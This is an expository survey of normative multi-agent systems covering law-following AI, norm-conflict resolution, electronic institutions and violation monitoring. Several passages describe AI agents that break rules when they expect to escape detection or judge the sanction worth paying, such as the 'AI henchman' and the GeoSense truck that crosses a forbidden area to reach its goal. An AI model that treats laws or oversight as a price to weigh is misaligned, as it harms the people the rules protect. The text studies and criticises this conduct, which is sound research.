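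O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for a loyal agent that treats the law as a means to an end and breaks it when this helps its principal and it expects to get away with it. If its principal is liable for the harm it causes, a henchman has a reason to avoid violations, especially those that are easy to detect and trace. It reasons like the price-list agent but weighs its principal's costs instead of its own. A law-following AI is also loyal, but it refuses to act illegally even if its principal orders it to.

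O'Keefe and colleagues' strongest case is government. Immunity rules often protect officials and the state from being held accountable afterwards, so a violation can bring almost no sanction even if everyone sees it. More monitoring would not make a henchman comply. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a government staffed by henchmen would be more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people, because human employees may refuse an unlawful order.

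*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, quotes their argument that agency law developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law and are accountable for breaking it. A human accountant whose employer tells her to falsify the books can go to prison for it, which gives her a reason to refuse. A program has no such reason unless someone builds one in. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and to require designs that fulfil those duties.

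The proposal rejects the first step of the price objection, but it still leaves room for some weighing. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting an agent take an action that may turn out to be illegal. This risk is different from the risk of getting caught. Suppose an agent is preparing a tax return, and the fine for an illegal deduction is $1,000. One deduction has a 10% chance of being illegal, and the tax office will certainly examine it. Another is certainly illegal, but has a 10% chance of being examined. The expected fine is $100 in both cases, so a henchman would treat them the same. A law-following agent might claim the first deduction but would have to refuse the second.

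O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, rather than asking agents to obey every law perfectly. They are unsure whether to require agents to follow the law outside high-stakes settings. A missed review deadline would fall well outside these priorities, so an agent could choose to miss one and accept the sanction while still refusing to commit fraud.

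The price problem also arises for humans when sanctions are used to get them to build such agents. O'Keefe and colleagues expect there may be a market for henchmen, and they propose, among other remedies, fining or suing those who develop or use them. A company would then have reason to compare the profit with the expected penalty. For settings such as government, they also favour requiring anyone who wants to deploy an agent to demonstrate first that it follows the law.

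A critic of an earlier informal version, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, objected that the idea is redundant because an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously a good idea. The reply was that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it in pursuit of their objectives. The 2025 article adds that laws in a democracy have legitimacy because they come from a public process. The critic's point also assumes that the AI follows the preferences of people in general, whereas an AI henchman follows those of its principal, who may be the person the law is meant to restrain.

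Obeying the law may not be enough either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI systems. For example, large numbers of trading agents might learn to get around rules written to stop humans from manipulating markets. Many laws also depend on what a person intended, and it is unclear how to apply them to a program. These questions remain open, and the Institute for Law and AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise discussions among more than forty scholars but are not meant as a consensus statement.

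A programmer could build a small version of a law-following agent in N-2APL by ranking the sanction for fraud above every goal and every other sanction. The scheduler would then reject any plan with fraud among its listed effects, even when nobody was watching, because it treats every sanction as certain. But someone would have to list "fraud" as an effect of each plan that amounts to it. O'Keefe and colleagues want to avoid this kind of advance coding. They rely instead on current AI systems' ability to read laws in ordinary language, and say these systems can reason about legal texts "with some reliability".

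## Norms that conflict with each other

A law-following agent refuses to break the norms that apply to it, but sometimes it cannot comply with all of them. If one norm requires a rescue crew to enter a zone and another forbids anyone to enter it, the crew breaks a norm whether it goes in or stays out. This differs from the conflicts between obligations and desires in BOID, because it would arise even for an agent with no desires.

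*Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, a 2017 survey by Santos, Zahn and colleagues, defines a normative conflict as a situation in which fulfilling one norm violates another. The simplest case is an obligation and a prohibition on the same action. Many researchers also count a permission that clashes with a prohibition, although an agent can avoid any violation by not using the permission. Elhag, Breuker and Brouwer therefore called this second case an inconsistency rather than a conflict. Kollingbaum and Norman call it a conflict and use "inconsistency" for the clash between an obligation and a prohibition. Under either name, an agent that wants to use its permission cannot tell whether it will be sanctioned.

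### Conflicts that the wording does not show

In a direct conflict, the two norms govern the same action by the same agent, so a program can detect the conflict by comparing them. Detecting an indirect conflict also requires information about the world.

Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, give an example from a rescue operation. The commander of team A must evacuate aid workers stranded at position (40, 50), and helicopters may not fly in bad weather. Comparing these norms directly reveals no conflict, because one is about evacuating and the other about flying. But the program also has a rule that evacuating an area consists of gathering intelligence about it, flying a helicopter there and lifting the people out. The program applies the obligation to each of these parts, so the commander also has a duty to fly. The weather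 has turned bad, so this duty conflicts with the ban.

It makes sense to pass an obligation down from an action to its parts, because anyone who must do the whole must do every part. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues' definition also passes prohibitions down. A ban on evacuating an area would also ban gathering intelligence about it, which is part of the evacuation. The program would then report a conflict with any duty to gather intelligence, even though an agent could gather it without evacuating anyone.

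Other conflicts come from roles. In one algorithm that Santos and colleagues describe, a norm for a university spreads to its institutes, then to their professors, and finally to John, one of those professors. An agent with two roles can inherit norms that conflict. Laurence Cholvy and Frédéric Cuppens used the example of a soldier who is ordered to kill an enemy but, as a Christian, must not kill. Delegation can also create a conflict, such as when a lieutenant gives a task to a sergeant who is under a ban that doesn't apply to the lieutenant.

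Two obligations can also conflict without any prohibition. A crew with one pump can't drain two flooded zones at the same time, but moving one deadline by a few hours might remove the conflict.

### Finding an overlap

Take an agent with two norms about deploying sensors:

- It must deploy sensors to zones 1 to 10. The obligation is active from day 1 to day 5.
- It must not deploy sensors to zones 8 to 15. The prohibition is active from day 4 to day 9.

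Vasconcelos and colleagues write the obligation as O deploy(sensor, X) with 1 ≤ X ≤ 10 and the prohibition as F deploy(sensor, Y) with 8 ≤ Y ≤ 15. Their program checks for a conflict in three steps.

1. Match the actions. The program uses unification, which means finding values for the variables that make two expressions identical. Setting Y equal to X does this here. The agents and their roles have to match in the same way. If one norm were about sensors and the other about pumps, the match would fail and there would be no direct conflict.
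2. Combine the constraints. X must now lie between 1 and 10 and also between 8 and 15, which leaves 8, 9 and 10. If the ban began at zone 11, no value would satisfy both norms.
3. Compare the periods. Both norms are active on days 4 and 5.

The program therefore reports a conflict over zones 8 to 10. Whether the agent can satisfy both norms depends on what the obligation requires. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume for simplicity that a norm covers every value of its variables, so the agent would have to deploy to all ten zones. But they acknowledge that obligations normally require only some value, and their definition of compliance requires only one action within the obligation's scope. Under that definition, the agent can satisfy both norms by deploying to zone 3, so the reported conflict is a false alarm. Compliance would be impossible only if the ban covered all of zones 1 to 10.

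Timing can also produce false alarms. Even an agent that has to reach every zone could deploy to zones 8, 9 and 10 during the first three days, before the ban takes effect. The test shows where two norms might conflict, but a planner would still have to check whether the agent can avoid the conflict.

### Narrowing one of the norms

Once the program finds an overlap, it can curtail one norm, which means narrowing it until the two norms no longer overlap. To curtail the ban, the program makes one copy of it for each limit in the obligation and adds the reverse of that limit to the copy.

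- Reversing X ≥ 1 gives X < 1. No zone from 8 to 15 satisfies this, so the program discards the copy.
- Reversing X ≤ 10 gives X > 10. This leaves a ban on zones 11 to 15.

The agent can now deploy to all ten zones. If the program curtails the obligation instead, the obligation covers only zones 1 to 7 and the ban stays the same. Using separate copies avoids the error in the early version of ν-BDI, which required both reversed limits to hold at once.

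Curtailment suits prohibitions better than obligations. Suppose an agent must make one deployment anywhere in zones 1 to 10, and a prohibition covers zones 3 to 5. Curtailing the obligation would split it into one for zones 1 and 2 and another for zones 6 to 10, so the agent would have to make two deployments instead of one. Splitting a prohibition doesn't cause this problem, because prohibiting each piece separately forbids exactly what prohibiting all the pieces together would.

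In the rescue, the program can curtail the flying ban so that the commander may fly to (40, 50). Alternatively, team B could use its land-based helicopters, which the weather does not affect, but it needs intelligence that team A is forbidden to share. The program can curtail that ban too, so that team A may share information about that one location with one contact. Curtailing a ban does not change the facts behind it, so flying through the storm would be no safer. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave the choice to the people in charge, and the program shows them where the norms clash and what each solution would change.

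The program must also be able to undo its changes. If the authorities withdraw the duty to deploy sensors, the ban should cover zones 8 to 15 again. The program therefore keeps a history of the norms. To remove one, it returns to the state before that norm arrived and adds all the later norms again.

This bookkeeping can require a lot of computation. If a new norm has to give way to ten existing norms with four constraints each, the program may create 4¹⁰ copies of the new norm, or about a million. If the ten existing norms give way to a new one with four constraints, it creates only 40 copies. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely in practice, and suggest managing each activity's norms separately.

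### Deciding which norm gives way

Curtailment still requires choosing which norm to curtail. Most of the methods in the survey rank the norms, often by principles borrowed from law. The norm that prevails may be the one from the higher authority (*lex superior*), the more recent one (*lex posterior*), or the more specific one (*lex specialis*).

Vasconcelos and colleagues write such principles as policies that the program consults. A recency policy, for example, curtails the older norm. If the program finds no policy for curtailing the existing norm, it curtails the new one by default, which is the opposite of what a recency policy does.

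The principles also do not apply to every conflict. Santos and colleagues report that Murat Şensoy and others apply recency only when the same authority issued both norms, since comparing dates across authorities can be misleading. They apply specificity only when both norms belong to the same organisation and the narrower one can count as an exception to the other.

A system can also let the agent resolve conflicts between norms. Nir Oren and others proposed in 2008 that the agent draw a graph in which each point is a norm and each line joins two conflicting norms. The agent removes a line if it clearly prefers one of the two norms, such as one from its boss, and then drops norms until no conflicts remain. One of their methods keeps the largest set of compatible norms. If norm A conflicts with B, C and D, which are compatible with one another, the agent drops A and keeps the other three.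 This is a poor choice if A is a duty to save a life and the others are about paperwork.

Another agent in the survey, ANA, adds its motivation for fulfilling one norm to its motivation for violating the other, does the same with the norms swapped, and picks the option with the higher total. These totals include rewards and punishments, so ANA can treat two norms of equal standing differently because one carries a larger fine. More recently, in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, Joyce (2025) returned to graphs and arguments to keep the most important and relevant norms.

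### When recency and specificity disagree

Suppose a norm permits crew 1 to enter zone 9 to service the pumps, and a later norm forbids anyone to enter zone 9. The crew must stay out if the more recent norm takes precedence, but may enter if the more specific one does. Both norms come from the same authority, so ranking them by authority doesn't resolve the conflict.

Published systems settle this in different ways. García-Camino and others rank norms by date, specificity and importance, applying the criteria in sequence where necessary, so the designer has to decide which criterion comes first. In the procedure of Vasconcelos and colleagues, the outcome depends on the order in which the program checks policies. It first checks for a policy that curtails the existing norm, so a recency policy would bar the crew even if the designer had also added a specificity policy in the crew's favour.

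Kollingbaum and Norman's NoA architecture uses both principles. If one norm's scope lies entirely inside the other's, the narrower norm prevails. If the scopes only partly overlap, the more recent norm prevails. The old permission covers one crew in zone 9 and the ban covers everyone in zone 9, so the permission is narrower and the crew may enter.

If the old permission instead lets crew 1 enter any zone, the two scopes only partly overlap, because the permission covers other zones and the ban covers other people. Recency therefore applies, and the newer ban keeps the crew out of zone 9. The crew has lost access to zone 9 because its permission became broader. One can defend this result by arguing that whoever wrote the narrower permission had zone 9 in mind, while whoever wrote a general one may not have. But the result would surprise a designer who broadened the permission to give the crew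 more freedom.

Whether the crew should enter the zone depends on why the authority issued the ban. If it wanted to keep sightseers away, the crew should still service the pumps. If it had discovered toxic gas in the zone, the old permission is out of date and the crew should stay out. The norms have the same dates and scopes in both cases, so no rule based only on these can be right in both. The authority could state whether the ban overrides earlier permissions, or the program could ask before letting anyone in.

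### Checking norms before the agents run

A designer who checks the norms before starting the system has time to rewrite them and can ask the people who wrote them what they meant. But the designer has to anticipate what the agents might do. Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2008), in *Managing conflict resolution in norm-regulated environments*, point out that actions can lift prohibitions, fulfil obligations and revoke permissions, so the set of norms changes as the agents act. A check at run time deals only with norms that actually arise, including any introduced after launch. However, it has to work quickly, and an agent may already have committed itself to one of the conflicting norms before the conflict is found.

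Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions*, check an entire institution in advance. In their model, agents act only by sending messages, and a protocol specifies which messages can follow which. Every complete path through the protocol is therefore a possible dialogue. The institution's norms are either integrity norms, which forbid certain combinations of messages, or obligations, which require certain messages to follow others, as when the winner of an auction has to pay.

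The program picks a path, fills in details such as names and prices, and tests the resulting dialogue against the norms. The institution is norm consistent if at least one dialogue violates no integrity norm and leaves no obligation unfulfilled. If each detail has a finite list of possible values, the program always reaches an answer, but the work can grow exponentially with the number of details. Five details with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and ten give ten billion.

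Passing this test guarantees little. If an auctioneer names the winner only after closing the sale, the winner must then pay, and an integrity norm forbids payments after closing, every winner has to break a rule. But the institution still counts as consistent if the protocol allows an auction in which nobody bids, because that dialogue creates no obligation to pay and violates no norm. A more useful test would require a compliant dialogue in which each obligation arises.

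### What the methods cover and miss

All the detection methods Santos and colleagues reviewed can find direct conflicts, and many can find some indirect ones. Most of the algorithms whose running time they could assess are linear or polynomial, so the running time grows at a manageable rate. They could not confirm the claimed running times of several others because the publications left out parts of the procedure. They concluded that no single method is best and the choice depends on what the norms need to express and whether a working implementation exists.

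These methods all compare norms two at a time, so they miss conflicts that arise only among three or more. For example, an agent with two hours to spare can fulfil any two of three one-hour obligations, but not all three. N-2APL's scheduler would detect this conflict because it adds up the time for all the plans, but only when the agent was already deciding what to do.

Detecting indirect conflicts also depends on what the designer has written down. If the designer hasn't specified that evacuating the aid workers involves flying, the program won't detect a conflict between the duty to evacuate and the ban on flying. Vasconcelos and colleagues admit that listing these relationships between actions for a realistic setting takes careful work with experts. Santos and colleagues add that most methods that both detect and resolve indirect conflicts work only within a particular architecture.

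The survey also found almost nothing on the moral side of these conflicts. Cholvy and Cuppens resolve the Christian soldier's dilemma by ranking his roles, and in their example the soldier's duty to kill prevails. They accept that the ranking may depend on the individual, especially in moral dilemmas. Their logic shows what follows from either ranking but gives no reason to prefer one.

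## Electronic institutions and the choice between preventing and punishing violations

Resolving conflicts between norms does not ensure that agents follow them. The operator of an open system cannot build compliance into the agents, because other people own their code, so it has to enforce the norms from outside the agents.

Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, in *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two ways to deal with norm violations, using the example of a road for self-driving cars. Regimentation makes a violation impossible, as when the road authority closes a lane. Enforcement leaves the violation possible but attaches a sanction to it, as when a camera records a speeding car and the authority fines its owner. Some norms are hard to regiment, such as a motorway speed limit, because speed bumps are not a realistic option there.

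### Social laws

An early approach relied on programmers to cooperate rather than on preventing or punishing violations. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a planned building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single person could program them all, and if the robots negotiated whenever their paths crossed, they might have to do so at every step.

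A social law is a restriction that every programmer obeys and can assume the others obey too. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, the robots avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate. The law limits each programmer's options but makes the other robots more predictable.

Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out traffic laws for robots on a square grid. If the robots can't sense one another, they can avoid collisions by moving constantly along one fixed route that snakes through every point. But this is slow. On a 100 by 100 grid, a robot has to travel 9,999 steps to reach the point just behind it.

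A better law assumes that robots can detect others one step away. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and sets special rules for the blocks between streets. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that no collisions occur and that, if the grid is large and has relatively few robots, a robot can complete a trip of t steps in about t + 2n, where n is the length of the grid's side. If n is 100, a trip of 100 steps would take roughly 300.

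### The difficulty of finding a useful law

In the general version of the theory, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), each of which forbids action a in any state where condition φ holds. One pair in the traffic law might be (move up, the robot is in an odd-numbered street). The designer lists the states that matter, such as the robots' possible destinations. A law is useful if every agent can get from any of these states to any other by a legal plan that works whatever the other law-abiding agents do.

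A law can fail this test by being too loose or too strict. With no restrictions, other robots can block any plan, while a ban on all movement prevents collisions but also keeps every robot from reaching its destination.

The number of possible laws makes the search hard. Ten states and four actions give forty state-action pairs, each of which a law can allow or forbid, so there are more than a trillion possible laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, though it becomes manageable under certain conditions. Designers can tolerate a slow calculation because they do it only once, before the agents start, but exponential growth still limits the size of the systems they can handle. Sometimes they don't need to search because a useful law is obvious, such as keeping to the right on roads. When several laws are useful, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000),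 in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, propose choosing among them by minimality and simplicity.

Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged a larger gap in the theory. The theory assumes that agents obey the law, but when each agent has a different designer, following some laws may be irrational. For example, a delivery company in a hurry could gain by sending its robot down the left side of an empty corridor while everyone else keeps right. The theory includes no way to prevent the company from doing this or penalize it.

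### The parts of an electronic institution

An electronic institution provides this control by making agents interact only through software that applies the rules. Many of the examples are auctions, where the rules are strict and the participants have opposing interests. In *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, Arcos, Esteva and colleagues describe a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers name prices. They specify it with ISLANDER, a tool that lets a designer draw most of an institution as diagrams.

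The agents need a shared language because different people wrote them. The institution defines the kinds of message that agents can send, such as "inform" and "request", and a vocabulary for describing the trade. It also defines roles. Only the institution's own staff agents can act as trade manager. Outside agents enter as traders and can then become buyers or sellers, but no agent can be both a trader and the trade manager.

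All interaction takes place in scenes, which are meetings with a fixed protocol. The trade manager matches traders who are interested in the same commodity in the meeting room, and those traders hold the auction in a trade room. The designer draws each protocol as a graph in which the points are stages of the conversation and each arrow is either a timeout or a message that a particular role may send at that stage. An arrow can also have a condition, for example that each new bid must be higher than the last.

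Another graph, the performative structure, links the scenes and determines which roles can move from one scene to another and when a new scene can open. There is one meeting room, but several trade rooms can be open at once. A trader becomes a buyer or a seller when moving from the meeting room to a trade room.

Norms carry obligations from one scene to another. Noriega's *Regulating Virtual Interactions* describes an electronic version of the fish auction in Blanes, on the Catalan coast, with separate scenes for bidding and for settling accounts. A buyer who wins a box of fish in the auction room acquires an obligation to pay in the settlement scene. Before the institution opens, ISLANDER checks that agents can reach the scenes where they have to fulfil their obligations.

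### What happens to an illegal bid

AMELI is the program that runs institutions designed in ISLANDER. It assigns each outside agent a component called a governor, and the agent can communicate only with its governor. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues show in *AMELI* what happens when a buyer called BIGWire tries to bid for 0 units at 18 euros in the double auction.

1. BIGWire sends the bid to its governor.
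2. The governor forwards it to the scene manager, the component in charge of that trade room.
3. The scene manager compares the bid with the messages allowed at this stage of the auction and finds that it violates a condition in the specification.
4. The scene manager does not deliver the bid, and the auction stays at the same stage. The governor informs BIGWire that its action has failed.

If the bid had been valid, the scene manager would have moved the auction to its next stage and sent the bid to the recipients' governors.

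AMELI can block the bid without access to BIGWire's code, and BIGWire doesn't need to understand norms. For similar reasons, De Vos (2025), in *Normative Systems*, calls institutions a "non-invasive way to constrain software components". Blocking the bid also leaves nothing to punish, because the other traders never receive it.

A governor can enforce a prohibition by blocking messages, but it cannot make an agent send the message that an obligation requires. When a buyer accepts an offer, its governor records the debt and adds a rule that deletes the record once the buyer pays. The institution can also refuse to let the buyer leave until it has paid. But if the buyer's program crashes or disconnects, the debt remains unpaid.

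The fish auction avoids this problem by not leaving payment to the buyer. The auction house checks each buyer's credit before the bidding. In *Communicating Open Systems*, d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues describe how the auctioneer's declaration that a box is sold triggers the transfer of money from the buyer's account. The buyer therefore has no opportunity to default.

Noriega's claim that governors make it impossible for agents to break such an institution's conventions is true only of actions that pass through the governors. The fish auction also depends on fishermen bringing their catch to the auction house instead of selling it directly to buyers. A governor can't stop a private sale on the quay, so the auction house has to rely on contracts with the fishermen.

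D'Inverno and colleagues let each agent decide which scenes to join, when to speak and what to say, so Vàzquez-Salceda (2005) goes too far in criticising ISLANDER for fixing interactions so rigidly that agents have no room for autonomous behaviour. A buyer can choose its own bidding strategy, but it cannot break a rule and accept the penalty, so it has no use for a norm-aware agent's ability to weigh sanctions.

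### What counts as a bid

In Blanes, the auctioneer calls out falling prices for a box of fish until a buyer says "mine", which commits the buyer to pay for the box. The same word would create no commitment in a café. It does at the auction because of a constitutive norm, which makes one thing count as another within an institution. Such norms are usually written as "X counts as Y in context C", a form that comes from the philosopher John Searle. Here, saying "mine" counts as a bid while the auctioneer is calling prices.

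Constitutive norms work differently from obligations and prohibitions. If shouting "mine" counts as a bid, a buyer who shouts "yours" has failed to bid but has not violated the norm. In some auctions buyers bid by raising a hand instead, and Noriega explains that the auction treats any other gesture as a silent "no".

In *Modeling Agent Institutions*, Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues distinguish brute facts, which are physical, from institutional facts, which depend on rules. The arrival of BIGWire's message at a computer is a brute fact. A bid is an institutional fact, so BIGWire would have made one only if its message had fitted the protocol. AMELI can therefore regiment bidding by not counting invalid messages as bids.

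This method also works for physical actions if a message can stand in for them. D'Inverno and colleagues give the example of correspondence chess, in which players send their moves by post, email or homing pigeon. An illegal chess move has no effect if the opponent ignores it. But a truck that drives into a closed area is physically there even if the institution doesn't recognise the entry.

### Organisations that respond to violations

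2OPL is a language for programming organisations that allow violations and then impose sanctions. Dybalova and colleagues connected it to N-2APL, the language for norm-aware agents, and believe theirs was the first implementation of N-2APL. They used the two languages to program GeoSense, a game in which pursuers search a map for a truck carrying imaginary radioactive waste. If the truck enters a forbidden area, it loses 500 points. If a coordinator asks a pursuer to take a radiation reading at a location, the pursuer has 15 seconds to do so or loses 300 points.

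The 2OPL interpreter repeats a control cycle like that of the organisation in Alechina and colleagues' conference example, from observing the agents to imposing sanctions. The organisation and the agents communicate through a tuple space, which is a shared store of records. When the organisation posts a new prohibition for the truck, the truck's agent receives a notification and consults its ranking of goals and sanctions. In the published program, the agent ranks avoiding a 500-point loss below reaching a certain corner of the map but above dropping part of its load of waste. The truck will therefore cross the forbidden area to reach the corner, but not to drop waste.

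In this prototype, agents' actions update the tuple space directly. The organisation detects the truck in the forbidden area only after it has entered, so it can deduct points but cannot block the move. Dybalova and colleagues present the game as an illustration. They tried it only with software agents and give no figures on how often the agents violated norms or whether the penalties changed their behaviour.

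Another group of systems grew out of MOISE+, a model that describes an organisation in terms of roles, groups and shared goals. The programming framework JaCaMo combines Jason for the agents, CArtAgO for their shared environment, and S-MOISE+ for the organisation. Dybalova and colleagues classify S-MOISE+ as a system that regiments norms, but say that two related systems, ORA4MAS and NOPL, support both regimentation and enforcement.

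| System | How it applies norms | Who handles sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| AMELI | Blocks invalid messages | Nobody |
| S-MOISE+ | Regimentation | Nobody, if violations cannot occur |
| ORA4MAS | Regimentation or enforcement | The decision can be decentralised |
| NOPL | Regimentation or enforcement | An agent that has an obligation to apply them |
| 2OPL with N-2APL | Enforcement | The organisation itself |

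An agent in JaCaMo can take on a role in the organisation, but Dybalova and colleagues point out that Jason has no built-in way to reason about norms, deadlines and sanctions, so the programmer has to supply this reasoning. A weakness of NOPL is that the agent that ought to apply a sanction may neglect to do so. In 2OPL the organisation deducts points automatically.

### The argument for allowing violations

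Enforcement lets some violations happen that regimentation would have prevented, so it needs a justification. The usual reasons for it can be set out as an argument:

1. Designers cannot foresee every situation in which a norm will apply.
2. Norms sometimes conflict, so an agent cannot always comply with all of them.
3. In such cases, an agent that cannot deviate from a norm will fail at its task or do harm.
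4. Agents must therefore be able to violate norms.

The first premise is easiest to defend in medicine. Noriega notes that medical protocols have to leave physicians free to deal with atypical cases and unforeseen developments. An electronic auction has fewer surprises, because its designers decide what anyone can say at each stage. Moving the fish auction online still revealed a new problem, because two software agents with the same strategy could keep bidding at the same moment and halt the auction. A tie-breaking rule solved this, so an unforeseen case may call for a better norm rather than a right to violate the existing one.

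Designers can look for conflicts between norms in advance or rank the norms, but both methods miss some conflicts. Regimentation, which makes violations impossible, makes the remaining conflicts worse. Suppose one rule keeps buyers in the auction house until they have paid, and another rejects any payment after closing time. If the software regiments both rules, a buyer who wins the last box but hasn't paid by closing time can neither pay nor leave. Under enforcement, which punishes violations instead of preventing them, the buyer could pay late and accept a fine.

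The third premise needs the most qualification. Failing at a task can be harmless, as it was when AMELI rejected BIGWire's bid. In other cases the software could stop and ask a person. The premise also depends on the agent judging the situation better than whoever wrote the norm. A doctor at the bedside may know something that the people who wrote the protocol did not. But the truck in GeoSense breaks the rule to win, which is no evidence that the rule was wrong.

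The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that agents should be able to violate a norm when obeying it could do harm and they are likely to know something its designers did not. In *From Human Regulations to Regulated Software Agents' Behaviour*, Vázquez-Salceda similarly assumes only that violations can sometimes benefit the system as a whole. Fornara and colleagues suggest that electronic markets may need full regimentation, while systems for resolving conflicts may not.

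The choice between regimentation and enforcement depends on how much good and harm violations would do. Suppose that in one year, breaking a rule would do $1,000 of good on each of ten occasions. On five others, an agent would break it for selfish reasons despite the sanctions, doing $500 of harm each time. Regimentation would give up $10,000 of benefits to prevent $2,500 of harm, so enforcement would be better. If each selfish violation did $50,000 of harm, regimentation would be better, because it would prevent $250,000 of harm for the same $10,000.

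### Harm that a sanction cannot undo

Sanctions come too late if the harm is irreversible. Vázquez-Salceda recommends pairing each sanction with a repair, a plan for returning the system to an acceptable state. A repair works when a buyer has not paid, since the auction house can collect the money later or sell the fish to someone else. If a hospital transplants an organ into an incompatible patient, no fine or repair can undo the harm.

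The threat of a sanction can deter a violation before harm occurs, but only if agents take sanctions into account and expect to be caught. Fornara and colleagues observe that higher penalties for breaking contracts also make it riskier to sign them. They designed a system that adjusts its penalties to deter violations without discouraging agents from making contracts.

Where possible, it is safer to block an action that would cause irreversible harm than to punish it afterwards. AMELI can stop an invalid bid by controlling only the channel through which agents act, which is a counterexample to Vázquez-Salceda's argument that prevention requires full control over the agent. Similarly, an organ bank could refuse to release an organ until it received the result of a compatibility test, regardless of the requesting agent's intentions.

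The choice is difficult in medicine because mistakes can cause irreversible harm and unforeseen cases arise. A strict block might prevent a fatal mistake, but it might also prevent a life-saving exception. The organ bank could let a surgeon override the block if a second doctor agreed and both recorded their reasons. This would make a rash violation less likely, but finding the second doctor would take time the patient might not have.

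### A ban that names no action

Software can block only the actions it can recognise. Vázquez-Salceda gives the example of an organ allocation rule that forbids discriminating between patients by age. The rule is easy to write in deontic logic as F(discriminate(x, y, age)), where x and y are two patients. But an allocation program is very unlikely to have an action called "discriminate". Its actions are more like "assign this organ to this patient", so a governor that blocked every "discriminate" message would not enforce the rule.

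Blocking "assign" would stop all transplants, including the fair ones. If the program gives a kidney to a patient of 30 and not to one of 70, it may have done so because of age or because the kidney was a better match. The scene manager can't tell which, because the message is the same in both cases. Removing ages from the data might not help, because the program could still favour the young through something that correlates with age, such as retirement.

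Legislators often use abstract terms on purpose. Spanish law requires a living donor to consent but does not specify what counts as consent, so it can later cover electronic signatures without an amendment. To apply such a law, an institution needs constitutive norms that connect the law's terms to particular actions. In slides from a talk, Vázquez-Salceda (2005) lists signing a contract, carrying a will and telling one's family as actions that could count as consent.

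Another vague rule requires Spain's National Transplant Organization to ensure that the distribution of organs is "appropriate". The slides translate this rule into a procedure in several steps.

1. The abstract duty becomes a duty to ensure that an organ is appropriate for the recipient before assigning it.
2. "Appropriate" becomes two requirements, that the organ is of good quality and that it is compatible with the recipient.
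3. The quality requirement becomes a rule for AMELI. If an agent has sent the message "assign" in a certain scene, it must also send the message "quality ensured".

The earlier versions of the norm require the quality check before the assignment, but in the last one the obligation arises only after an agent has assigned the organ. Read literally, this lets an agent comply by assigning the organ first and confirming its quality afterwards. A protocol that accepted "assign" only after "quality ensured" would restore the order. Even then, the institution could record only that an agent had sent "quality ensured", which the agent could do without examining the organ.

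Vázquez-Salceda proposes keeping a record of how each procedure derives from the law, so that designers can find the parts of the program to revise when the law changes. If a protocol does not cover a situation, an agent could also use the record to trace the protocol's steps back to the norms they implement and adapt its behaviour to those norms. For example, if the usual quality test is unavailable, an agent that knows the step exists to ensure quality can look for another test, whereas an agent that knows only the protocol can either stop or skip the step.

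## Detecting violations

An organisation that allows violations and punishes them afterwards must detect them. A monitor is the component or agent that observes behaviour and checks whether anyone has violated a norm. It is sound if it flags only violations, and complete if it flags all of them.

If 10 of 100 reviewers miss a deadline, a monitor that flags eight of them and nobody else is sound but incomplete. A monitor that flags all 10 late reviewers as well as five punctual ones is complete but unsound. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a monitor that never flags anyone is sound and one that flags everyone is complete. An unsound monitor leads to unfair sanctions, while an incomplete one weakens deterrence because violators are less likely to be caught.

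### Four questions about monitoring

*Monitoring norms*, a 2018 survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, examines what monitoring is, what monitors observe, who monitors, and how. It defines norm monitoring as finding out whether someone complies with given norms. A designer with a formal specification of an agent can sometimes prove in advance that it will comply. The operator of an open system has no such specification and must judge the agents by what they do.

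The norm determines what a monitor has to observe. For most legal and social norms, the monitor needs to observe only outward behaviour, such as messages and movements, but for a norm about how an agent reasons, it needs access to the agent's internal state. The monitor may also have to interpret raw data to detect a violation. If a station forbids leaving luggage unattended, for example, a program has to infer from the cameras' video frames that someone put down a bag and walked away.

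The monitor can be a central authority, the other agents, or the agent itself. A central monitor has all the evidence in one place, but monitoring stops if it fails. Several monitors can divide the work, but they have to exchange information, which delays detection. Agents that monitor one another have their own goals and may gain by staying silent or reporting falsely. Dastani and colleagues call this strategic monitoring and list it as an open problem.

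The survey found that most architectures for normative systems, including AMELI and MOISE+, assumed a monitor without implementing one. AMELI can partly do without a monitor because it blocks invalid messages, but a system that relies on sanctions needs one.

### Tracking an obligation

A run-time monitor keeps a record of each norm instance and updates it as events arrive. In the language that Yan and colleagues designed, an obligation starts as "active" and ends as "fulfilled", "unfulfilled" or "inactive". For example, when the organisers assign a paper to a reviewer, the monitor creates an active obligation to review it. After each later event, the monitor checks whether the obligation still applies. If the authors withdraw their paper, the obligation becomes inactive and the reviewer has not violated it. Otherwise, the obligation is fulfilled when the review arrives, or unfulfilled if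 the deadline passes first, and the monitor reports a violation only if it is unfulfilled.

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives a similar procedure for obligations and prohibitions. The procedure needs to store only whether each norm is currently active, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of states it examines.

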